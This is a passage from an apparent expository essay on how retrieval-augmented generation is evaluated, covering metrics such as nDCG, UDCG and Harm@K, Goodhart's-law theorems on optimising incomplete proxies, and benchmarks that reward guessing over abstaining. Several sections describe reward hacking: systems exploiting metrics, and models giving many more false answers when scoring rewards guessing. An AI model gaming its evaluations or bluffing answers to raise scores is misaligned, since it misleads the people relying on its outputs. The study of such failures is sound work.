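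F1 combines precision with recall, which removes most of the incentive to return very few documents. A system that returns only one of five relevant documents scores 0.33, despite perfect precision. Returning many irrelevant documents also lowers F1, but the metric penalises an off-topic passage as much as one that states a plausible wrong answer, even though the wrong answer usually does more harm.

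Evaluators of ranked lists often use nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). Each item has a gain g, which is higher for more relevant items and zero for irrelevant ones, and items further down count for less:

DCG = g₁ / log₂(2) + g₂ / log₂(3) + … + g_k / log₂(k + 1)

nDCG = DCG / DCG of the best possible ranking

An irrelevant passage can lower nDCG only by pushing a relevant one further down. If a query has only one relevant passage and it ranks first, nDCG is 1.0 whatever the other passages contain.

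nDCG's discount for position suits people, who may stop reading partway down a page, but a language model receives the whole list. Trappolini and colleagues moved one relevant passage through a set of irrelevant ones and gave each arrangement to Qwen 2.5 7B. As the passage moved down, nDCG fell steadily, while the model's accuracy fell at first and then recovered as the passage approached the end of the prompt.

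### Scoring harm in health searches

Evaluators scored harmful search results separately before RAG became common. From 2019 to 2022, TREC ran tests on health questions, such as whether to put ice on a burn. A page with wrong medical advice can do more damage than an irrelevant one, so the organisers wanted systems to actively avoid such pages.

*Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, 2021) describes a scoring scheme that ranks useless pages above misleading ones. Assessors judged how useful and credible each page was, and whether it supported the treatment in question. The organisers used these judgements to order pages by preference, from 12 for very useful, correct pages of excellent credibility, through 0 for useless pages, down to −3 for incorrect pages of excellent credibility.

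Clarke and colleagues decided against nDCG because it "ignores the incorrect information". They compared each system's results with two ideal rankings, one of helpful pages and one of harmful pages. Each comparison gives a compatibility score, which is higher when the system's results are more like the ideal ranking. A good system scores high against the helpful ranking and low against the harmful one.

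| System | Helpful | Harmful | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 baseline | 0.122 | 0.144 | −0.02 |
| BM25 results reordered by a language model (mt5) | 0.195 | 0.153 | 0.04 |
| Best manual runs | about 0.298 | about 0.040 | 0.26 |
| A run that found very little (watmed) | 0.022 | 0.034 | −0.01 |

Reordering pages by relevance raised the harmful score as well as the helpful one, because a page with bad advice about burns is still relevant to a question about burns. The best manual runs did much better by also promoting pages that agreed with the correct answer. These runs had an advantage because people had reworded each question to match that answer.

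The run in the last row shows how someone could game the difference between the two scores, because it found almost no helpful or harmful documents yet beat the baseline. An empty list would score zero for both help and harm, and a difference of zero would have beaten 19 of the 41 automatic runs. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Maistro and colleagues, 2022) still made the difference the primary measure. By then the incentive to return nothing mattered less, because the best run scored 0.350 for help and 0.089 for harm, and only five runs had a difference below zero.

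This kind of scoring takes a lot of labour. In 2021, the assessors had time to judge only 35 of the 50 questions.

### UDCG

For language models, the most direct attempt to count harm is UDCG (Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain), which Trappolini and colleagues proposed in October 2025. It gives each passage p a utility for a question q, and the utility can be negative:

u(q, p) = R × (1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p))

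R is +1 if the passage contains the answer and −1 if it does not. For an irrelevant passage, the utility is the negative of its distracting effect. For a relevant passage, the utility is an estimate of how likely the model is to find the answer in it, so a passage too convoluted for the model to use has low utility.

For a list of k passages, UDCG combines the average positive and negative utilities:

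UDCG = σ(sum of positive utilities / k + γ × sum of negative utilities / k)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1, and γ sets the weight on harm. Trappolini and colleagues use γ = 1/3, so a fully distracting passage subtracts a third of what a fully usable one adds.

Suppose a search returns five passages with utilities of 0.9, −0.8, −0.3, −0.1 and 0:

Positive part = 0.9 / 5 = 0.18

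Negative part = (1/3) × (−1.2) / 5 = −0.08

UDCG = σ(0.10) = 0.525

Replacing the worst distractor with a nearly harmless passage, one scored −0.05, raises UDCG to σ(0.15), or 0.537, but does not change recall, precision or nDCG. The rise looks small partly because UDCG can only range from about 0.42 to 0.73 when γ is 1/3.

Trappolini and colleagues tested the metric on five question sets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA, the English part of NoMIRACL, and the biomedical set BioASQ. Six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered the questions: three versions of Llama and one model each from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. For each question, the researchers drew ten lists of five passages from the top 25 search results. They ranked the lists by outcome, with correct answers first, abstentions next and wrong answers last, then measured how well each metric reproduced that order.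 The table shows each metric's correlation with that order, averaged over all 30 pairs of model and dataset.

| Metric | Average correlation with answer outcomes |
|---|---|
| nDCG | 0.54 |
| Hit rate (at least one relevant passage) | 0.56 |
| Precision | 0.58 |
| UDCG | 0.64 |

The paper reports an improvement over nDCG of up to 36%, or 10 points. The 10 points match these averages, but a rise from 0.54 to 0.64 is a relative gain of about 18%. The gain over precision is about 11%.

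Less than half of that gain comes from counting harm. On Natural Questions, precision had an average correlation of 0.55. Grading relevant passages by how well the model could use them raised it to 0.58, and also penalising distractors raised it to 0.61. The harm term had a good chance to matter in this test, because half of the lists contained no relevant passage and only that term could distinguish between them.

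Counting harm did more to prevent wrong answers than to produce correct ones. In another test, Trappolini and colleagues selected the best five of 25 passages, either by relevance labels alone or by utility. For Llama 3.3 70B, choosing by utility raised correct answers from 78.4% to 80.2% and cut wrong ones from 9.5% to 3.0%, while abstentions rose from 12.1% to 16.7%. In a medical or legal system, having fewer wrong answers could make this method more useful than one would expect from the modest correlations.

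A system could also exploit UDCG because it divides by k. If the system controls how many passages it returns, one safe passage can score higher than a more complete list. A single passage with a utility of 0.9 scores 0.71. Adding a second relevant passage, with a utility of 0.7, lowers the score to 0.69, even if the answer depends on both. Precision has the same fault, and fixing k removes it.

When a question requires two passages, the reader still sees each one alone, so it may abstain on both, and both then score close to zero. Trappolini and colleagues did not test such questions.

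A developer could also use the utilities to choose the passages, as in the best-five test. The search would then get a high UDCG by construction, so the score would no longer be independent evidence that the search works. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, raise the general problem of evaluation and retrieval becoming the same operation, for example when a language model acts as the judge.

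### Harm@K and the rarity-aware score

*Practical RAG Evaluation* (Dallaire, November 2025) took the opposite approach and kept harm out of the main score. A language model grades each passage from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (contains the key elements of the answer). The main score, RA-nWG@K, adds up weights for the top K passages and divides the sum by the highest total possible for any K passages from the same pool.

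Grade 5 always has a weight of 1. The lower grades have weights that depend on how common they are, where n₃, n₄ and n₅ are the numbers of passages with each grade:

Weight of grade 4 = 0.5 × n₅ / n₄, up to 1.0

Weight of grade 3 = 0.1 × n₅ / n₃, up to 0.25

Grades 1 and 2 have a weight of zero. The weighting is meant to stop a system from making up for a missing decisive passage by returning many fairly good ones. If a pool has 2 passages of grade 5 and 10 of grade 4, each grade-4 passage is worth 0.1. A system that returns both grade-5 passages and 8 irrelevant ones scores 2 / (2 + 8 × 0.1), or 0.71, at K = 10.

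The retriever would score the same 0.71 if the eight irrelevant passages were strong distractors, or if it had returned only the two good ones. The score therefore ignores the harm done by irrelevant text, as recall does. Dallaire left this out deliberately, reasoning that recent models, if well prompted, can resist even distractors on the right topic, and that a built-in penalty would make the metric go out of date. Dallaire calls this a hypothesis and leaves testing it to future work.

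For readers that are easier to distract, Dallaire recommends reporting a separate figure:

Harm@K = passages of grade 1 or 2 among the top K / K

In the example, Harm@10 is 0.8. Reporting this figure separately means a good main score cannot hide it, but the definition probably misses the most harmful passages. Grade 3 covers text with "related notions but insufficient" information, which is close to the definition of a distractor. Such a passage adds a little to the main score and does not count as harm, although it usually does more damage than a completely unrelated passage, which counts in full. A system could therefore lower its Harm@K by replacing unrelated passages with distractors.

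Dallaire also offers little evidence that the main score predicts answer quality. Adding a second pass to reorder the candidates raised that score from 0.566 to 0.804 and the share of good passages found from 0.592 to 0.835. But both figures come from the same grades, so they would probably rise together even if the answers didn't improve.

### Recall as a predictor of answer quality

Studies find that recall is a useful but incomplete predictor of answer quality. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* compared many automatic metrics with human ratings. One of the strongest was claim recall, from the RAGChecker toolkit, which measures how much of the reference answer the retrieved text supports. It had a correlation with the ratings of close to 0.7. According to the paper, measuring document relevance is unlikely to explain such a strong correlation by itself.

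Recall predicts answer quality less well when the system discards some of what it retrieves. In *Recall Is Not Enough*, Bala (2026) gave a small model only 160 tokens of evidence per question, so software had to select snippets from the retrieved documents. On 500 questions from HotpotQA, recall in the top five results had a correlation of 0.31 with answer quality, measured by word overlap with the reference answer. Checking whether the answer appeared in the selected text gave a correlation of 0.50. Even when the search had found every relevant document, the answer was missing from the selected text 27% of the time, though in some of these cases the text paraphrased it.

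Bala's check works only because of the 160-token limit. The check ignores the text around the answer, so without the limit a system could pass by including everything.

*How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?*, from December 2025, looks for a metric that works when the number of relevant documents is unknown. GPT-4o-mini answered questions from the top K results, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 against an answer based on all the relevant documents. Each question had 2 to 15 relevant documents. With abstracts of scientific papers, the best answers came when K was close to the number of relevant documents. With simpler text, lists longer than that still helped, probably because the model could ignore the irrelevant parts more easily.

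The paper proposes a metric called T, which subtracts for irrelevant documents and does not require the total. For n documents returned, t of them relevant:

T = (1 − α) × t − α × (n − t) / n

The parameter α sets the weight on irrelevant documents. T predicted answer scores better than an F score did on most of the scientific abstracts and on HotpotQA split into sentences, worse on MS MARCO (a set of web search questions), and about equally well on the other two datasets. It generally beat nDCG except on long lists of scientific abstracts. Part of its advantage over nDCG may come from tuning, since the paper reports T and F at the α that gave the highest correlation, and nDCG had no such setting.

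T predicts well but would make a poor training reward. The table applies T, with α = 0.5, to the three systems compared earlier. It also shows a simpler version from the same paper, which subtracts α for every irrelevant document instead of averaging.

| System | Relevant | Irrelevant | T | Version without averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1.90 | 1.5 |
| B | 5 | 15 | 2.13 | −5 |
| C | 5 | 995 | 2.00 | −495 |

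T ranks C, which returns the whole collection, above A. Because T averages the penalty, the penalty can never exceed α, and at this setting one more relevant document makes up for any number of irrelevant ones. Without averaging, the penalty keeps growing and C comes last by a wide margin. However, the version without averaging predicted answer scores less well than T on the scientific abstracts and the HotpotQA sentences. On those datasets, a developer who chose the metric that correlated better with answer quality would choose T, which is easier to exploit.

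### Recall in nearest-neighbour search

In vector databases, which search stored embeddings, recall can have the opposite fault and penalise a harmless change. Comparing the query with every embedding is slow, so most systems use approximate nearest-neighbour (ANN) search, which may miss some of the closest embeddings. Recall here means the share of the k exact nearest neighbours that ANN search returns, whether or not they are relevant to the question.

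*ANN Search* (Dimitropoulos, 2026) tested how much this kind of recall matters for answers. Llama 3.1 8B used ten passages to answer each question. Dimitropoulos lowered recall from 1.0 to 0.4 by replacing up to six of the ten nearest passages with the next nearest ones. On three datasets with reference answers written by people, the average grade a language model gave the answers changed by less than 1%. On HotpotQA, for example, it stayed between 9.13 and 9.19 out of 10. The similarity between the generated and reference answers varied by up to 5.1%.

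The paper recommends a distance-based metric called 1/Ratio. It divides each returned item's distance from the query by that of the true neighbour at the same position, averages these ratios and takes the inverse. If none of the ten returned passages were true neighbours but each was only 2% further away than the true neighbour at its position, recall would be 0 and 1/Ratio about 0.98. Across five search methods, reaching a recall of 0.95 took on average between 1.9 and 9.4 times as many distance calculations as reaching a 1/Ratio of 0.95.

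This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's. The replacements were the closest available, so they were the mildest errors an approximate search could make. Grades near 9 at every level may also mean that the grader was too lenient to detect a loss. 1/Ratio tracked answer quality closely partly because neither changed much, so a metric that always equalled 1 would also have looked accurate.

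Average recall can also hide the queries that fail. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *Towards Robustness*, found that applications built on databases with the same average recall can perform differently, because some databases do very badly on hard queries. They propose reporting the share of queries whose recall exceeds a chosen minimum. Their finding is compatible with Dimitropoulos's, whose experiment gave every query the same recall, so that at a recall of 0.4 each question still had four of its ten nearest passages. A real database with an average recall of 0.4 might serve some queries perfectly and return nothing useful for others.

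In *Semantic Recall for Vector Search*, Kuffo, Tsakalidou and colleagues (2026) calculated recall using only the relevant neighbours. They took the 100 nearest documents for each of 250 queries and had Gemini 2.5 label which were relevant. About 40% of the queries had 15 or fewer relevant documents among the 100, so for those queries ordinary recall mostly measured how well the search found irrelevant ones. For queries with fewer than 20 relevant documents, ordinary recall was 0.762, while recall of the relevant documents was 0.903.

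Ordinary recall also rewards a search for finding irrelevant neighbours, so developers were using extra computation to retrieve documents that nobody needed. Restricting recall to relevant neighbours fixes that. Tuning the search for this measure cut computation by 14% without reducing the number of relevant neighbours found, but the measure still does not penalise a system for returning irrelevant ones.

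### Metrics tied to one reader model

UDCG predicts answer accuracy better than the older metrics because it depends on the model that reads the results, but this dependence makes scores hard to compare over time. In the worked example, UDCG rose from 0.525 to 0.537 when a harmless passage replaced the worst distractor. The same rise would occur if a newer model ignored that distractor in the original results. A team that changed its reading model and its search system together could not tell from the score which one had improved. UDCG also requires the reading model's output probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide.

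Leaving the reader out makes scores comparable but requires guessing how future readers will behave. Dallaire guesses that distraction will fade. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval*, argue instead that filtering out noise is becoming the main problem in retrieval. In their experiment, Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, answered 43.2% of questions correctly with one relevant passage and at most 26.6% after they added nine irrelevant ones. That loss is large, but it is weak evidence about a model released in 2026. Dallaire's guess is also uncertain, given how much accuracy Gemini 2.5 Pro lost to distractors written for each question.

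Some harms of irrelevant text do not depend on how easily a model is distracted. Sending 30 passages of 500 tokens each, instead of 10 such passages, raises the input cost of 1,000 questions from $6.25 to $18.75 at the prices Dallaire lists for GPT-5. A page that recommends a harmful treatment is also wrong whichever model reads it. An evaluation can count length and false information in the same way every year, and report distraction as a separate score that developers recompute for each new model. UDCG's method needs fairly little compute for this, because the relevance labels can be reused and each passage takes one short prompt and a single predicted token.

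## What theory says about costs a metric leaves out

Economists and computer scientists have proved several general results about measures that leave out something people care about. Each result depends on conditions, and recall meets only some of them. These conditions help explain why optimising recall, which ignores irrelevant documents, can produce a useless search system in one setting and do little harm in another.

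### Paying for one task among several

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the best-known model of this problem in 1991. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, summarise its main result: effort shifts from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones. If a firm pays call-centre staff for each call they finish, and nothing extra for solving the caller's problem, the staff will use their limited time to finish more calls and will solve fewer problems.

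Wang and Huang apply the model to AI training. The quality of an AI system's work has several dimensions, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The system divides a fixed budget of effort, such as computation, among all the dimensions, and extra effort on any one of them brings diminishing returns. It behaves as if each dimension had one of these weights:

Measured dimension: λ × r + (1 − λ) × w

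Unmeasured dimension: (1 − λ) × w

Here w is how much the developer values the dimension and r is its weight in the evaluation. λ lies between 0 and 1, and is higher the more the system's behaviour is driven by the evaluation rather than by goals the system already shares with the developer. Wang and Huang prove that every unmeasured dimension gets at most the effort it would get under the best allocation, and that overall quality is lower than it could be.

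For example, a search system might have two jobs, finding relevant passages and screening out irrelevant ones. The developer values them equally (w = 1), but the evaluation measures only the first (r = 1). Suppose the quality of each job is the square root of the effort spent on it, and total effort is 100 units.

| λ | Effort on finding | Effort on screening | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
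| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |

When λ is 0.5, effort on screening falls by more than half, but total quality falls by only 5%. The theorem gives the direction of the distortion, but the resulting loss of quality can be small.

The theorem also compares the system with the best possible one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to this standard in theoretical work generally, because a system can fall short of the best outcome and still be useful. They propose comparing it with a baseline, which is what would happen if nobody deployed the system. All three rows of the table might be far above that baseline. Pandey's small models fell below it, because they answered fewer questions correctly with search results than without them.

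Wang and Huang's theorem states that unmeasured dimensions get strictly less effort than they should whenever every dimension gets some effort, but their proof is only for the case where effort is equally productive in every dimension. The result holds without that restriction, because if an unmeasured dimension kept its full effort, the measured ones would still gain effort and the total would exceed the budget.

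When an evaluation measures only one dimension, as recall does, that dimension cannot get too little effort, because any effort that leaves the other dimensions goes to it. Their further claim, that a measured dimension gets too little effort if its weight in the evaluation is lower than its value to the developer, therefore fails for such a metric. In the example with λ at 0.5, lowering r to 0.8 still puts 76 of the 100 units into finding.

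Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools. Each pair of tools can go wrong in its own way, and 10 tools form 45 pairs while 100 tools form 4,950. If developers add checks only in proportion to the number of tools, the share of dimensions they check falls toward zero. Wang and Huang count unchecked dimensions without considering how much each matters, and they do not prove that the loss of quality grows as the share falls.

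A single score can cover more than one dimension. F1, for example, penalises a search system both for missing relevant documents and for returning irrelevant ones. It is therefore a counterexample to the argument that a single overall score would not help because it covers only one dimension.

Wang and Huang acknowledge that omitting a dimension does less damage when effort on a measured dimension also improves the omitted one. For example, recall at a fixed k rises and falls with precision at k, so a developer who uses recall at 10 to choose between two rankings loses little by ignoring precision.

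### The omitted-attribute theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a stronger result for cases where the measured and unmeasured qualities compete for a resource. It describes the world as a list of attributes, and a person wants more of each. The proxy includes only some of these attributes and rises whenever one of them rises. If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value.

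The proof is short:

1. Suppose that the final state leaves an omitted attribute above its minimum.
2. Lower that attribute slightly, which frees some of the shared resource.
3. Spend the freed resource on an attribute that the proxy includes.
4. The proxy score is now higher, so the supposed final state was not the best one available, and the optimiser would not have stopped there.

The second step depends on the shared resource constraint, which limits how high all the attributes can be at once. Without it, lowering the omitted attribute would not improve the metric, so optimisation would not push that attribute down. In Amodei and colleagues' example, the box-moving robot breaks the vase only because the vase is in its way.

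Optimisation can drive an attribute to its minimum without leaving the person worse off overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the proxy is the sum of the first two. Optimisation then ends with revenue and engagement quality at 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of 14.1. The best possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. Optimising the proxy would therefore reduce total value if each attribute began at 4, for a total of 16, but increase it if each began at 3, for a total of 12.

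Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore need two more conditions to guarantee harm. The first is, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on each attribute can have this effect. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough, where how low depends on the level of total value being considered. Under these conditions, optimising the proxy for long enough takes total value below that level.

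In retrieval, the proxy attribute is the share of relevant documents the system finds, and the omitted attribute is how much irrelevant material it keeps out. The theorem then predicts a system that keeps out as little irrelevant material as possible, which is System C.

Recall does not meet the theorem's assumptions because it stops rising once a system has found everything relevant. The theorem fits expected recall better, because expected recall keeps rising as long as the system assigns some probability to having missed something relevant.

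The shared constraint also takes an unusual form in retrieval, where finding relevant documents conflicts with excluding irrelevant ones only because the system cannot reliably tell them apart. To catch one more document that might be relevant, it has to return many that probably are not. A better ranking reduces this conflict, and a perfect classifier would remove it.

A cap on the number of results limits how far the omitted attribute can fall, so the second condition for guaranteed harm fails. For example, a system that returns 20 documents from a collection of 1,000 always excludes the other 980, however hard its developers optimise for recall. Distractors among the 20 can still do harm, but the amount is bounded.

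Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two repairs, one of which requires the optimiser to hold every omitted attribute constant. Under this constraint, a proxy that correctly measures the value of the remaining attributes can rise only when total value does. A retrieval team could approximate this by comparing recall only between systems that return the same number of irrelevant documents.

The other repair is to revise the proxy during optimisation, so that at each stage it includes the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource. This guarantees improvement only if each stage is short and the optimiser does not waste the resources it takes from the omitted attributes. Chroma did something similar when it lowered the weight on recall during training, but it kept both recall and precision in the score throughout.

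### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues, whose theorem Jarmak cites, asked in 2022 whether any imperfect proxy is safe to optimise. Under their definition, as Marklund and colleagues summarise it, a proxy is hackable if it scores one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another that is truly better. Recall is hackable because it scores System C above System A. The tie between Systems B and C alone would not make it hackable.

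The theorem covers all stochastic policies, in which a system may choose between actions at random with any probabilities. Over this set, a proxy and a true reward can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

A hypothetical example with three policies shows why randomness matters.

| Policy | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
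| X | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Z | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Z with probability 0.51, otherwise X | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The proxy ranks X, Y and Z correctly, but the mixture in the last row scores higher than Y on the proxy and has a lower true value. Such a mixture exists whenever the two scores are not in a fixed linear relation, so even a very good proxy is hackable by this definition.

A metric may still work in practice, because the theorem establishes only that a wrongly ordered pair exists, not that training will choose between those two policies. In the example, maximising the proxy leads to Z, which is also the best policy, and the wrongly ordered pair differs in true value by only 0.09. The problem also disappears if the system can choose only X, Y or Z, as when a developer compares a few finished systems. Marklund and colleagues point out that we cannot tell whether a policy is beneficial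 or harmful just from knowing that the proxy that produced it is hackable.

### When strong selection stops helping

How far a developer can push a proxy depends partly on how large its errors can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy score as the sum of two parts:

Proxy = goal + error

As selection narrows to the candidates with the very highest proxy scores, the effect on the goal depends on the tails of the distributions of goal value and error, meaning how quickly large values become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution of people's heights, values far above the average almost never occur. In a heavy-tailed one, such as the distribution of wealth, they are rare but not negligible. A candidate with an extreme proxy score must have an extreme goal value, an extreme error, or some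 of both. If errors have the heavier tail, an extreme score usually results from error.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) sorts the possibilities for errors that are independent of the goal as follows.

| Tail of the goal | Tail of the error | Result of ever stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Light | The proxy stays informative and the goal keeps improving |
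| Light | Light | The goal keeps improving, although its correlation with the proxy falls toward zero |
| Light | Heavy | The goal stays below its maximum |
| Heavy | Heavy | Depends on which tail is heavier |

They call the second row "benign" and prove that it occurs for normal distributions in which the goal varies more than the error. If the error is independent of the goal and has a quarter of its variance, the selected candidates' average goal value is about 80% of the cutoff, however high the cutoff is. A falling correlation among the top candidates therefore does not by itself show that further selection is useless.

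The second row does not hold for every light-tailed distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an error that follows an exponential distribution, which is also fairly light-tailed. Selection raises the average goal value from 0.5 to 0.90 when the average error is 0.1, but only to 0.58 when the average error is 1. Once the cutoff is above 1, raising it further does not change either average, because it cuts every candidate's chance of passing by the same factor.

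El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors are heavier-tailed, even fairly mild selection on a proxy can backfire. By their rough rule, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 with the goal may be unsafe for selecting any group smaller than the top 14% of candidates. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

The two papers define harmful selection differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law "strong" when the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi use the term when the goal falls to its minimum. This cannot happen if the goal varies and the error is independent of it. A better candidate is then always at least as likely to pass the cutoff as a worse one, so the selected candidates are never worse on average than the whole pool, and excessive selection can at most undo the gains from milder selection.

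This protection disappears when the worst candidates tend to have the largest errors. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, candidates average a goal value of 1, and low values go with large errors. As the cutoff m rises, the selected candidates' average value falls toward zero, roughly as 1/m² for one heavy-tailed error and as 1/m³ for a lighter-tailed one. At a cutoff of 10, the averages are about 0.01 and 0.001. The lighter tail does more harm here, the reverse of the usual pattern. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the goal value falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance for every candidate.

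*Take Goodhart Seriously* uses these results to argue that harmful selection is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because nobody can write down the true goal precisely enough to measure the tails and find the turning point in advance. (It calls only the first row of the table "benign", where the goal has heavier tails than the error.) The proofs cover only particular distributions, so calling the harmful case a default is a judgement. Retrieval developers, by contrast, can look for the turning point by checking answers on a sample of questions, as the *LongRAG* team did. Researchers have also measured turning points for reward models.

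Recall cannot exceed 1.0, so it cannot keep rising as the scores in these theorems do. The closest match is still the case in which the error depends on the goal. With F1 as a rough stand-in for the goal, the error in recall is 0 for System A, 0.60 for System B and 0.99 for System C. System C is the worst of the three but has the largest error, so choosing by recall favours it over A.

Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can go wrong. Recall best illustrates the extremal variant, in which a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones. Higher recall usually goes with better answers among short lists of results, but not when a system returns the whole collection. The example fits poorly in one respect, because System C is extreme in the length of its list, which recall does not measure.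 A perfect search system would also have a recall of 1.0.

### A limited proxy with a limited optimiser

An incomplete proxy that is dangerous under strong optimisation might still be useful under weaker optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a result of this kind and also warns about very capable systems.

A proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about people's preferences before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. This minimum is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the proxy must cover. That number is large because any particular outcome may be unattainable. If each has a one in a million chance of being attainable, the proxy must cover about a million of them.

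The simplest version of this theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version assumes that an agent can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be impractically large, but their conclusion depends on how attainable the groups are.

Their more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an optimiser under a constraint. It starts with the policies that look equally good before anyone knows anything about the environment or people's preferences, and gives them equal probability. It then shifts probability toward those with higher proxy scores:

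Probability of a policy ∝ e^(c × proxy score)

The number c is the optimisation pressure. At c = 0 the proxy has no effect, and as c grows the optimiser concentrates on the highest-scoring policy. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however strict the limit on the information a proxy may contain, some proxy within that limit and some c above zero give better expected results than the starting point. This requires only that some starting policies have a chance of being truly better than others, since otherwise there is nothing to gain.

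A hypothetical set of 100 policies shows how optimising a proxy harder can first help and then harm. Fifty of the policies are good, with a true value of 1 and a proxy score of 1. Another 49 are useless and score 0 on both. The last policy exploits a loophole that gives it a proxy score of 2, but its true value is −1.

| Pressure c | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
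| 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 1.75 | −0.50 |

Mild pressure helps because the good policies far outnumber the loophole, but strong pressure does harm by favouring the loophole, which has the highest score. The proxy rises from each row to the next, so a developer who watched only the proxy would not notice when more pressure started to do harm.

The theorem does not show which proxy is useful or how much optimisation pressure to apply, and the improvement it guarantees may be tiny, so it cannot establish that recall in particular is worth using. Marklund and colleagues mention two common ways to limit the pressure: keeping a trained model close to its starting point and stopping training early.

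Retrieval developers can also limit what the optimiser can change. The developers of Harness-1, for example, capped the number of documents the agent returns.

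## Test scores that do not penalise wrong answers

Many tests of language models count correct answers and deduct nothing for wrong ones. Guessing can raise a model's score but cannot lower it, just like returning extra documents when a search system is scored on recall. A model can therefore score well while giving many false answers.

### Accuracy-only grading

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucinations persist partly because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing raises the expected score whenever p is above zero.

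OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. On 1,000 such questions, a model that always guessed would get about 3 right and 997 wrong, but it would still score higher on accuracy than a model that always said it didn't know.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, produces some false statements even when the text contains no errors. For example, a model cannot work out an obscure birthday from other facts in the data. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but a developer who judges the result by accuracy has no reason to do this.

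Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, which grades replies to real user requests on a 10-point scale. Under its rubric, "I don't know" may still score lower (3 or 4, for failing to help the user) than a fair answer with factual errors (5 or 6).

OpenAI illustrates the problem using results from two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others.

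| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |

o4-mini's accuracy was 2 percentage points higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting just 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

A later experiment shows that o4-mini's lead came from guessing. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran SimpleQA again with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. With no instructions about scoring, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and o4-mini 20.6%. When the prompt told the models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and scored 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%.

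GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose by 5.8 points, but its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, or almost ten more wrong answers for each additional correct one. These figures also suggest that the model was fairly good at judging when to abstain, since it was right on 43% of the questions it first answered but on only about 9% of those it added when told to guess.

Kalai and colleagues describe accuracy as rewarding guesses. More precisely, it rewards correct guesses and does not penalise wrong ones, so replacing a thousand abstentions with a thousand false answers leaves the score unchanged. However, a model that always guesses gives at most one wrong answer per question, whereas a search system scored on recall can return a whole collection of irrelevant documents.

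### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, in each question, to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

This penalty fits the inclusion threshold for documents, h / (b + h). For a test answer, the benefit b is 1 and the harm h is t/(1 − t), so

h / (b + h) = [t / (1 − t)] / [1 + t / (1 − t)] = [t / (1 − t)] / [1 / (1 − t)] = t

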